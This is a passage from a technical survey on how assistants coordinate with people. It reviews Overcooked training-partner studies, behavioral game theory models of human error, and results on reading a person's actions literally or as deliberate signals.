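The method worked well when the partners were programs. In the game with four goals, it scored 957 with partners it had not trained with, compared with 236 for the next-best method. In Counter Circuit it scored 168, which fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies. Choosing all states equally often lowered the score to 119, so avoiding the most harmful blocks helped.

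Training with fewer partners who make harmful mistakes can be a disadvantage for an assistant that has to guard against them. Suppose a designer of the confirmation game can stop a partner from either checking the folder's name or following some harmless habit. Without the check, the pair does best if the assistant asks, for a payoff of 7 instead of 10. At first the two blocks are equally common. Since half of all partners are ordinary copies, a quarter of requests are careless, and the assistant learns to ask. By the end, the weight on blocking the check has fallen to $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Only 2.4% of requests are then careless, so the assistant acts without asking. That would be right if people were careless 2.4% of the time, but the figure comes from a formula that keeps partners useful, not from observing people.

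### Training partners in levels

The partners in most training populations have fixed habits, but people adjust to whoever they are working with. Biswas and colleagues therefore trained partners in levels. They wrote three level-0 cooks by hand, each of which always makes one particular salad. The level-1 cooks trained with all three and learned to wait. In 86% of games, they committed to a salad only after their partner had. The researchers then froze these cooks and trained the level-2 program with ten of them. Nothing gets done if both cooks wait, so the level-2 program learned to go first. It went first in 80% of games with new level-1 partners, who usually followed its lead.

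The level-2 program succeeded in 82% of games with these partners, versus 63% for the same design trained only with level-0 cooks. Five other designs succeeded in 35% to 56% of games with their original training and 68% to 92% after training with level-1 cooks. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter more than the details of the program. But the test partners came from the same process as the training partners, which gave nested training an advantage.

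In a harder version, each partner can make only two of six salads. The program learned to pick up one ingredient, hold it and watch how its partner reacted. It succeeded in 77% of games, while no other design exceeded 41% with its original training. Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent based on the language model GPT-6.1, which had no training in the game. It succeeded 89% of the time when partners could make every salad, but only 33% of the time in the harder version, where its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

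Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training can't create private signals if the level-0 cooks use none, the lower levels stay frozen, and a single program can be a best response to every partner. The last condition rarely holds exactly, because a program takes time to find out which partner it has.

### What happened when people played

Four studies from 2026 paired programs trained in these ways with real people and compared the programs. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the partners' skill and the kitchen both vary during training, and the program is tested in kitchens it has not seen. It also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Ahmad and colleagues train a program that switches between a few skills, and reward it for skills that stay recognizable with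 different partners.

| Training method | People | Kitchens | Play with each program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | 40 | 5 | Five 60-second games | Highest score of seven programs in every kitchen (p < 0.001) |
| Nested levels (Biswas and colleagues) | 25 | 1 | Ten 40-second games | 79.6% of salads delivered, against 52.0% (p = 0.024) |
| Varied partners and kitchens (Zhang and colleagues) | 73 | 2, one per person | One game of 200 steps | Significantly higher score than five other programs |
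| Partner-aware skills (Ahmad and colleagues) | 19 | 5 | One 20-minute session | Higher score than one other program in every kitchen; no significance test |

The study by Biswas and colleagues gives the clearest evidence for a particular choice of training partners. The rival program, PACE, has almost the same design, but it trained only with level-0 cooks and received an extra reward for identifying its partner. People's success with the nested program rose over the five games of a round, while their success with PACE stayed flat, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = 0.008). People also rated the nested program as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 versus 2.56 out of 7). They rated it as more proactive too, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

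Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues rated the winning program as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It is hard to attribute the program's success to more varied partners, because in both kitchens where people played, its partners were the least varied of the four populations compared, as measured by how differently members of a population behave in the same situation. Practice in many kitchens may have mattered more than the variety of partners.

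Ahmad and colleagues report large differences, such as 198 points against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages and 60 against 46 in Coordination Ring. But they dropped six of their 25 recruits for not finishing both sessions. If some left because they were struggling, the averages may overstate how well the programs work with weaker players.

Kang and colleagues also counted events in the games with people. The table compares these counts with how well the same programs did with unfamiliar partners from other training runs, averaged over the five kitchens.

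| Training partners | Average score with programs from other runs | Soups delivered per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 154 | 1.2 |
| Programs saved at three stages | 224 | 1.4 |
| Population with a bonus for variety | 108 | 2.1 |
| Partners from a generative model | 153 | 1.4 |
| Copies that make 30% random moves | 126 | 2.6 |
| Copies and partners with blocked states | 279 | 2.9 |

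State blocking came first in both columns, but the rankings otherwise have little in common. Fictitious co-play, which uses programs saved at three stages, came second with other programs and tied for fourth with people. The method that came second with people replaces 30% of a copy's moves with random ones and has the program predict its partner's next move. Random moves are much like Selten's trembles at a fixed rate, so a method based on a very crude theory of error came close to the best result. Kang and colleagues also use random moves and partner prediction in their own method, and their tests with people don't show how much state blocking adds.

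### Results with human proxies

Many papers rely on human proxies because testing with people takes time. In the studies above, tests with proxies at least identified the same best method as tests with people. State blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens with both proxies and people. The program trained with varied partners and kitchens also did best with proxies. Ahmad and colleagues' program scored higher with a proxy than the competing program in every kitchen, for example 150 against 93 in Cramped Room.

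Proxies were less reliable in other respects. Both programs that Ahmad and colleagues tested scored higher in Cramped Room than in Asymmetric Advantages when paired with the proxy, but much higher in Asymmetric Advantages when paired with people. A designer who used the proxy to find out where people need the most help would have picked the wrong kitchen.

This isn't surprising, given how little data the proxies learn from. Zhang and colleagues' proxy for Forced Coordination learned from three recorded games. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* adds that a program trained with one imitation can exploit the quirks of another, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the program works well with people. The paper therefore doesn't use proxies to judge such programs and treats play with real people as the "gold standard".

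Tests with simulated partners can also favor the wrong version of a program. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write explicit rules for playing Overcooked. The full version predicts what the partner will do and chooses its action accordingly, while another version chooses without directly using the prediction. The second version did better in six of ten settings when the partners were five trained programs and a human proxy, but the full version had the highest average in all five kitchens when the partners were people.

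### Which mistakes do the partners leave out?

Practice with many partners does not remove the need for a theory of error. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible partner who adapts. Designers must therefore assume something about how partners adapt. Biswas and colleagues assume that people reason in levels, but acknowledge that some may adapt in other ways. They defend the assumption by citing the long record of such models in psychology, and plan to base future partners on human behavior.

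These populations may not contain the mistakes that matter to an assistant. The partners take detours, stand still, move at random or prefer certain chores. People also misunderstand rules, as the players of *ARC-AGI-3* did, and sometimes ask for one thing while wanting another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of partners and kitchens limits their program, and suggest broadening both. They also found that their program predicted skilled people's movements better than those of weaker players, so an assistant trained this way may be worst at understanding people when they most need help.

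Overcooked can't test how an assistant handles serious mistakes, because a cook's mistakes can at most delay the soup. The stakes were also low for participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues, who could earn a bonus of at most $2.50. Nothing in the game corresponds to deleting the only copy of someone's work, so the scores don't show whether the program would pause before doing something irreversible. A program that maximizes its average score learns to pause only if its training includes enough cases where acting immediately lowers its score.

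Both cooks also know the goal, whereas in an assistance game only the person does. This makes the level-2 program's behavior harder to interpret. It learned to choose a salad before its partner did, which works well when all three salads earn the same reward. If the person wanted a particular salad, choosing first would override their choice. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals for future work. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people made burritos with programs in a kitchen that neither player could see in full, but both players still knew what to make.

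Researchers can learn little about how people adapt over time from short sessions. In the studies by Kang, Biswas, Zhang and their colleagues, people spent only a few minutes with each program. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes hour-long sessions, some with two people and one program on the same team, but participants divided the hour among three programs.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) shows how people adapt to their partners over repeated games. Pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. People paired with a program didn't improve their score, but they gradually changed roles, delivering more of the soups themselves and leaving more of the onions to the program. A designer who looked only at these pairs' scores would have missed this adaptation.

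A similar change could be harmful in the confirmation game, where people have less reason to check their requests if the assistant always asks. Partners with fixed habits can't prepare the assistant for this, because they check just as often whether or not it asks.

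## Which model best predicts what people do in experiments

A designer who trains an assistant with simulated partners has to decide how those partners make mistakes, and the theories in the earlier sections differ on this. Equilibrium refinements treat mistakes as vanishingly rare, quantal response models make a mistake less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff, and level-k models attribute mistakes to reasoning that stops after a few steps. Economists can compare these theories in laboratory games, where they know every payoff and record every choice.

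### Testing a model on games it has not seen

A model with adjustable parameters can match the data used to tune it without capturing how people choose. *S Equilibrium* gives an example with two options, A and B, in which a level-1 player chooses A and a level-2 player chooses B. If 37% of people choose A, the level-k model fits perfectly by assuming that 37% of people are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, and it could fit any other percentage the same way.

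Researchers deal with this problem by tuning a model on one part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. Wright and Leyton-Brown split their data by game, so no model was tested on a game whose data had been used to tune it. They divided the games into ten parts, tuned each model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They repeated this nine more times with different divisions.

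Testing the models on new games often changed their ranking. Within a dataset, a model kept its rank from the tuning data only 45% of the time. One variant with eight adjustable numbers came fifth on the tuning data and fourteenth on the new games. Yet among 24 papers that had tested such models, Wright and Leyton-Brown found only three that compared the predictions of more than one of the leading models on new data.

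### Noise and limited reasoning in ten datasets

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published datasets containing 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In most of the games, each player had three options. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people made. A model that gave zero probability to even one of those choices would score zero on the whole dataset.

In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a fixed probability that a player chooses at random. The best-fitting probability was well over one half, so most of the prediction came from random choice. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioral model on all but two of the datasets.

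Neither noise models nor limited-reasoning models were clearly better. Quantal response equilibrium and a related noise model did better on five datasets, while level-k and the cognitive hierarchy did better on five others, including the pooled one. Quantal level-k, which combines noise with limited reasoning, was the best model overall, although some other model did significantly better on four of the individual datasets. On the pooled data, quantal level-k made the new choices about $10^{109}$ times as likely as random guessing would, compared with about $10^{90}$ for the cognitive hierarchy. These numbers are so large because they multiply small advantages over many choices.

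One would expect this pattern if people make both kinds of mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that step-by-step reasoning is a real mental process, but say that errors whose rate depends on how much a person loses by making them may simply approximate behavior better than errors at a constant rate.

### How many steps do people take?

In the introduction to their paper, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that people reason 0.51 to 0.59 steps ahead on average, well below the usual 1.5. In their detailed analysis, the average is between 0.70 and 0.76. The estimate fell to 0.22 in the four games with more than five options per player.

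These figures are probably lower than the number of steps people actually think ahead. In the cognitive hierarchy, everyone above level 0 chooses perfectly given their beliefs, so the only way to account for a careless choice is to place the person at level 0. When Wright and Leyton-Brown let the higher levels make noisy choices too, the estimated average rose to 1.12 steps. They recommend this version for predicting one-off games. It has only two adjustable numbers, the average number of steps and the precision of choices, and it predicted slightly better than quantal level-k, which has five. The precision is 0.20 when payoffs are in cents. With two options, someone above level 0 would then pick the worse one about 12% of the time if it seems to be worth 10 cents less, and 45% of the time if the difference seems to be one cent.

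An average of 1.12 steps still puts 33% of people at level 0. Other researchers' estimates range from 0% to 42%, and some who fit step models assume that nobody is at level 0. The high estimate has some direct support from Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski, who examined the strategies people described and placed between 20% and 42% of them at level 0.

In the confirmation game, this share is enough to make asking the better choice. If a third of users choose at random and everyone else is always careful, about 16% of requests are careless, so Act averages 5.1 and Ask averages 7.8. Noise among the other users strengthens the case for asking. These figures assume, as before, that level-0 users are careless half the time.

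### Reasoning that gets noisier with each step

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, combine noise and limited reasoning in another way. In their Quantal Hierarchy model, a person reasons about others' reasoning, but each further step is noisier than the last. The precision at step $k$ is

$$\beta_k = \beta\gamma^k,$$

where $\beta$ is the precision of the person's own choice and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the precision falls to 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. The person stops when the noise drowns out the payoffs. If $\gamma$ is 1, the noise doesn't grow, and the model becomes a form of quantal response equilibrium.

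Evans and Prokopenko tested the model on four kinds of games. People chose simultaneously in guessing games like the one in Nagel's experiments and in games where they decided whether to enter a market that might be overcrowded. They took turns, as a person and an assistant usually do, in bargaining games and in the centipede game, where two players repeatedly choose between ending the game and letting a growing prize pass to the other. The table shows each model's average rank for predicting held-out data.

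| Model | Average rank, 1 to 5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Quantal Hierarchy | 1.37 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 1.75 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 3.20 |
| Level-k | 4.12 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4.55 |

Quantal response equilibrium predicted behavior best in the guessing games, which is surprising because those games supplied much of the original evidence for level-k. On data from laboratory sessions, its typical error was 0.027, compared with 0.191 for level-k.

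The comparison put level-k at a disadvantage because it assumed that everyone reasons to the same depth and makes no random errors. In the market game, level-k did best when it assumed that every player chose at random. The researchers also fitted the models separately to each game, so they tested predictions of further choices in the same game. That is easier than predicting choices in a new game, which an assistant would have to do whenever it faces an unfamiliar task.

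### A study of 2,416 games

Researchers chose the games in the pooled datasets, often to test two theories against each other. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had a computer generate 2,416 games instead. Each player had two options, and payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points. A total of 4,673 people in the United States played 20 games each online, making 93,460 choices. They faced a new opponent in every game and got no feedback until the end. One randomly selected game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

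To find out how much there was to predict, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the payoffs of a game and predicts what share of people will choose each option. It contains no theory of how people reason. They then scored every model by its "completeness", meaning how far it gets from random guessing towards the accuracy of the network. If $E$ is the average squared error of the predictions,

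$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{network}}}.$$

They average this with a similar score based on $R^2$, which measures how well the predictions follow differences between games. The table combines results from the journal article with more detailed figures from the preprint, Zhu and colleagues (2024). The last column shows the typical error in predicting the share of people who choose an option.

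| Model | Completeness | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 16 |
| Level-1 with noise | 77.5% | 16 |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and a separate noise level for the other player | 86% | 14 |
| Level-2 with the same additions | 86% | 13 |
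| Level-2 with both noise levels set game by game | 96% | 10 |
| Mixture of levels, with the mixture and both noise levels set game by game | 97% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

The score of 22% for Nash equilibrium (24% in the preprint) overstates how well it predicts people's choices, because the score uses only $R^2$. By squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than random guessing. It often predicts that everyone will choose the same option, which is a large error when only 60% do.

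Quantal response equilibrium, which models noisy choices, and the level-2 model, which models limited reasoning, both reach 86% in these results once they allow for risk aversion and for people who misjudge how noisy others are. Each player has only two options, so the two theories often predict the same choice, and these games can't separate them as well as games with more options. Letting the amount of noise vary from game to game improved predictions more than choosing one theory over the other.

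The results also held in a follow-up experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. The mixture model from the first experiment had an $R^2$ of 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the network and 0.76 for the level-1 model with noise and risk aversion.

### Noise depends on the difficulty of the game

Zhu and colleagues next looked for features that make people's choices noisier. They used the level-2 model to estimate people's precision in each game, and then searched for properties of the payoffs that predicted it. People were less precise if:

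- they needed more steps of reasoning to reach an equilibrium;
- comparing the options involved larger trade-offs, because one was better in some cases and the other in others;
- their own payoffs varied more or could be higher;
- their highest possible payoff was larger compared with the other player's.

People were more precise in games with an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff. Together, the features explained about a third of the variation in precision. An index built from them correlated modestly (between 0.21 and 0.24) with how long people took to choose and, in the follow-up experiment, with how unsure they felt.

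The confirmation game is easy by these criteria. The person does better by being careful whatever the assistant does, so they face no trade-off, and the equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff. The second property holds in every common-payoff game, because the best outcome for one player is also the best for the other. But real users don't see a table of payoffs, and their difficulty may come from something the index doesn't measure, such as a list of forty folders with similar names.

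An assistant that assumes the same precision for every task can choose badly even if its estimate is right on average. Suppose the precision $\lambda$ in the confirmation game is 0.15 for half of all requests, which are easy, and 0.05 for the rest, which are hard. An assistant that assumes 0.1 throughout will act at once and expect an average of 8.6. It will actually average 7.1, with 9.7 on easy requests and 4.5 on hard ones. Always asking would average 7.5. An assistant that could tell the two kinds of requests apart would act on the easy ones and ask about the hard ones, for an average of 8.6.

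The two large studies suggest different ways to find out when to ask. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's preferred model, a third of people don't think strategically, so an assistant should try to learn whether its user does. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use to measure difficulty, everyone reasons two steps ahead and makes more mistakes in harder games, so an assistant should pay attention to the task. Replacing the fixed level in this model with a mixture of levels raised its completeness by only one point. But Zhu and colleagues predicted the share of people choosing each option, not what each person did over 20 games, so their results can't rule out lasting differences between people. Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels in one family of games didn't predict their levels in another, which is a further reason to look at the task first.

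### Small changes in payoffs

Paired games show more directly when Nash equilibrium fails to predict behavior. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt present ten games in which people behaved much as Nash equilibrium predicts. When Goeree and Holt changed the payoffs in each game, behavior differed greatly from the prediction.

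One of Goeree and Holt's pairs of games is a version of the traveler's dilemma. Nash equilibrium predicts the lowest claim whether the bonus for undercutting is large or small. Most people made that claim when the bonus was large, but they made high claims when it was small. Quantal response equilibrium can explain both results. Goeree and Holt describe their results as generally consistent with simple intuition about payoff asymmetries and noisy reasoning about what others will do.

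The ten successes provide weaker support for Nash equilibrium than they seem to. Wright and Leyton-Brown reanalysed the half of the games that fit into a payoff table. In the games selected because people had behaved as predicted, Nash equilibrium did better than quantal level-k if the researchers picked the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the data. Its predictions were still poor when averaged over all the equilibria of each game. A designer who relies on equilibrium has to choose one before the user acts, so they can't count on the better result.

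### When everyone prefers the same outcome

The best joint plan can fail to predict what people do even in games where the players agree on which outcome is best. The minimum-effort game is a well-known example. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and their payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group but falls with their own effort. Any outcome where everyone chooses the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one where all choose 7. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), large groups consistently failed to coordinate on high effort.

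High effort is harder to justify in a larger group. Suppose each unit of the group's lowest effort pays everyone 20 cents, and each unit of a person's own effort costs them 10 cents. If all choose 7, each earns 70 cents, and if all choose 1, each earns 10 cents. Someone who raises their effort by one unit pays 10 cents for certain and gains 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least as high, so the increase is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half. It is worthwhile with one partner who is 95% likely to choose high effort, but with fourteen such partners, the chance that all of them do is $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, which is slightly too low.

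Each of the seven equilibria is strict, so all of them survive sufficiently rare trembles. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, notes that traditional refinements therefore don't explain the pattern, which seems to come from people's uncertainty about what others will do.

Noise models can explain it, and they also predict that people's choices depend on the cost of effort. If a unit of effort costs 2 cents, adding a unit is worthwhile when there is more than a 10% chance that the others will match it. If it costs 18 cents, that chance must exceed 90%. The Nash equilibria are the same in both cases. Goeree and Holt later varied the cost in games with two and three players, and people chose less effort when it cost more.

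The game differs from an assistance game because each player pays for their own effort. Still, it suggests that a plan is riskier when it needs many people to do their part. An assistant that helps one person keep a shared calendar depends on that person's reliability. If it serves a team of fifteen and its plan fails whenever anyone forgets to enter a meeting, it should expect the plan to fail about half the time, even if each member is 95% reliable.

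### Do people know how noisy others are?

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people err but know how often others do. Several experiments contradict this, as people seem to overestimate how often others err. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted quantal level-k to their pooled data, level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players seemed to assume it was only 0.05. In the model that Zhu and colleagues fitted, people's own precision averaged 9.3, while the precision they attributed to others averaged 1.1, so they apparently expected others to choose almost at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the gap in their estimates may partly reflect people who correctly expect to meet some level-0 players.

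*S Equilibrium* asked people what they expected others to choose. In one game with three options, R, B and Y, 88% of people chose B, but on average they expected only 52% of others to do so. No version of quantal response equilibrium that satisfies the regularity conditions of Goeree and colleagues can make B the most popular choice in this game. If people had correct beliefs and mostly chose B, Y would pay more than R, so noisy players would choose Y more often than R. But when Y is more common than R, Y also pays more than B, so B can be the most popular choice only if people's beliefs are wrong.

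Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, propose a theory that drops the assumption of correct beliefs. It has two conditions:

- People choose an option more often the better they believe it to be.
- Their beliefs may be wrong, but must rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would.

M equilibrium has no precision or average depth of reasoning to estimate, and it predicts a range of behavior instead of exact percentages. Goeree and Louis tested it with five versions of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and level-k each predict the same behavior in all five versions, but people's choices and beliefs differed substantially from version to version, and their beliefs didn't match what others did. The results were consistent with M equilibrium.

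In the confirmation game, this theory allows two outcomes. In one, fewer than 6.9% of requests are careless, and the assistant acts more often than it asks. In the other, between 6.9% and 50% are careless, and it asks more often than it acts. The theory doesn't predict which will occur, so a designer would still have to measure how often users are careless, but only precisely enough to tell whether the rate is above or below 6.9%.

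*S Equilibrium*, by Goeree and Bernardo García-Pola, criticises M equilibrium because such wide ranges are hard to prove wrong. The paper adds a parameter that narrows or widens the predicted range. Ranges that covered 5% of all possible behavior captured 58% of the observed choices. People's beliefs were often inaccurate, but in 78% of cases they pointed to the same best option as correct beliefs would have. The paper also reports that statistical tests reject the choices predicted by level-k and quantal response equilibrium in most of its games, and the predicted beliefs in all of them.

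This is consistent with the success of noise and step models in the larger studies. With enough data, a test can reject a model that is wrong by a few percentage points, but an assistant may still do well with such a model. Users' wrong beliefs are more of a problem when the assistant's plan depends on those beliefs. If users expect others to behave almost at random, a plan that needs users to predict the assistant's exact response may fail even when they choose sensibly given their beliefs.

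### What the experiments leave out

Most of this evidence comes from games that people play once, with a stranger, and without seeing the result, whereas a user may work with the same assistant every day for months. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that equilibrium theories may be more useful when people have a chance to learn, although they also cite evidence that repeated play doesn't always converge. In the market game that Evans and Prokopenko analysed, people moved closer to equilibrium over five blocks of rounds, and describing their play required a higher $\beta$, a higher $\gamma$ or both. A precision estimated in a user's first week could therefore be too low by the third month.

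The players' goals also differed from those in a common-payoff game, where both players get the same payoff in every outcome. Zhu and colleagues' program drew payoffs at random, which would rarely produce such a game. Many of the games therefore put people partly in conflict, and some of the behavior modeled as noise may be generosity, spite or a wish for fairness. These motives would have less influence in a common-payoff game.

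The experiments provide little evidence about slips in Norman's sense, because someone who reads a payoff table and clicks on one of two rows has few chances to mistype a name or follow an old habit. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most 50 cents in the study by Zhu and colleagues. They warn that a payoff table leaves out much of real life, where outcomes and other people's intentions can be unclear.

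A model that predicts choices well may not be the best one for working out what someone wants. Both the participants and the researchers could see the payoffs, so nobody had to infer a goal. All the opponents were also people. Participants who expected another person to choose almost at random might expect software to be much more consistent, or might have no idea what it would do.

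## Whether it is safer to read actions literally or as deliberate signals

An assistant inferring someone's goal must also assume something about how much thought the person gave to being understood. A literal person acts only to achieve the goal, while a pedagogic person also chooses actions that show the goal to the assistant. A literal assistant assumes the person is literal, and a pragmatic assistant assumes the person is pedagogic. Researchers often number these types as levels, but different papers start counting in different places. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the assistant will meet has to decide whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate how far the person thinks ahead.

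### Do people signal their goals?

People act differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) told some participants to do a task and others to show it to a partner, whose success would affect their bonus. In the first experiment, participants walked across a grid to one of three possible goals. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination sooner. People who were showing the task took that route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing it.

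The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or took away two points per step, which gives eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew which colors were safe. Those who were showing the rules walked over safe colored tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and some stepped back and forth between two safe colors. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues then ran a standard learning program, designed to read actions literally, on both sets of paths. It still inferred the rules more accurately from the people who were showing them, so an assistant that reads actions literally also benefits when people teach.

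A pragmatic assistant, which reads actions as deliberate signals, should be able to benefit more than one that reads them literally. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes, with only the person knowing which. When the person chose noisily with a precision of 5, a pedagogic person, who acts to signal the recipe, and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal person and a literal robot. At a precision of 1, the person was so erratic that these rates fell to 29% and 24%. The robot had the correct model of the person in both pairs, so these figures don't show what happens when its model is wrong.

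### The ranking of the four pairings

Milli and Dragan looked at the mismatched pairs. (Anca Dragan had also worked on the paper by Fisac and colleagues.) They define the four types in order, each in terms of the one before:

- The literal person follows some starting strategy.
- The literal assistant plays a best response to the literal person.
- The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does.
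- The pragmatic assistant plays a best response to the pedagogic person.

Let $U$ be the expected payoff of a pair, with the person named first. Milli and Dragan prove that in every common-payoff game

$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic}).$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

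1. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic person, so the literal assistant can't do better with that person.
2. By definition, the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does.
3. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal person, so the pragmatic assistant can't do better with that person.

So an assistant that reads actions literally when the person is trying to teach it never does worse than one that reads actions as deliberate signals when the person isn't trying to teach it. In this sense, overrating people is worse than underrating them.

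This doesn't settle which assistant to build, because a designer chooses the assistant but not the person, and the two mismatched pairs contain different people. The pragmatic assistant is the better choice for pedagogic people, and the literal assistant is the better choice for literal people. The proof doesn't show how large these advantages are, so the better choice on average depends on the game and on how many people are pedagogic. The proof does guarantee that the literal assistant's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic assistant's. The literal assistant's worse result comes with a literal person, and the pragmatic assistant does no better with that person.

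The second step also assumes that teaching helps. Someone who tries to teach but only confuses the assistant doesn't fit the definition of a pedagogic person, so the ranking doesn't apply to them.

### When people were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking with the colored-tile data, which Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. A literal program and a pragmatic program each used the recorded paths to infer which of the eight sets of rules was true. The pragmatic program used a model of teaching from a later study, in which Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's settings to match how people demonstrated the task.

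As the proof predicts, the pragmatic program did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal program did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal program also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic program did better than the literal one, so its difficulty with real teachers came from the ways they differed from the model.

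Some of those real teachers may not have been teaching much. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70.0% of them. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task. Milli and Dragan then simulated a group of teachers in which 30% behaved literally. The pragmatic program's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal program's accuracy hardly changed.

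This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic program would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify. They argue that such unknown differences are the best reason to prefer a literal assistant.

These are early results from one small task. The people in the teaching group believed that another person would watch them, and they might signal differently to a machine. The two readings did not differ significantly in that group, so the data support the claim that literal reading did no worse there, but not that it did better.

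### Why better predictions can lead to worse guesses

To improve the pragmatic program, Milli and Dragan tried giving it a more accurate model of teachers, in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model, but the program's guesses about the rules did not improve.

They use an example with nine observations to show that guesses can even get worse. In a concrete version of their abstract example, three people walk to the kitchen and six to the garden, and each first turns left, goes straight on or turns right. Two models agree about the people going to the kitchen but disagree about those going to the garden.

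| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, observed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | none |
| Kitchen, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Garden, observed | none | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Garden, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Garden, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine moves four times as likely as model B does. But model B is better for inferring the goals when an assistant sees only the moves and starts from even odds. With either model, the assistant correctly identifies the goal of everyone who turns left or right. The models differ on the three people who go straight on, one to the kitchen and two to the garden. With model A the assistant gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so the joint probability of the three true goals is $(1/2)^3$, or 0.125. With model B it gives the garden 2/3 and the kitchen 1/3, so the joint probability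 is $(2/3)^2(1/3)$, or about 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 here, which would reverse the comparison, but its own tables give 0.148.)

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. If $m(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a model gives to move $x$ under goal $\theta$, and $p(\theta)$ is the assistant's initial belief, then

$$m(x \mid \theta) = \frac{m(\theta \mid x)\, m(x)}{p(\theta)}.$$

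A model can therefore score well on prediction either by identifying the goal from the move, $m(\theta \mid x)$, or by predicting which moves are common regardless of the goal, $m(x)$. Only the first helps the assistant. Model A's lead comes from the second, because it predicts more right turns.

Model B also benefits because its exaggeration happens to offset another error. The assistant starts with even odds, although twice as many people are going to the garden. If it started with the right odds, model A would give 0.148 and model B only 0.128. So correcting one wrong assumption can make an assistant worse if that assumption was offsetting another.

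Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) later showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of human behavior can, at worst, lead an assistant to infer a goal far from the person's real one. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal the assistant gets badly wrong. To do so, they had to change the person's behavior at precisely the actions the assistant had recorded, and real people are unlikely to deviate in exactly this way.

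They also found a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the goal changes in one direction must not become attractive again further along. If $\theta^*$ is the true goal and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

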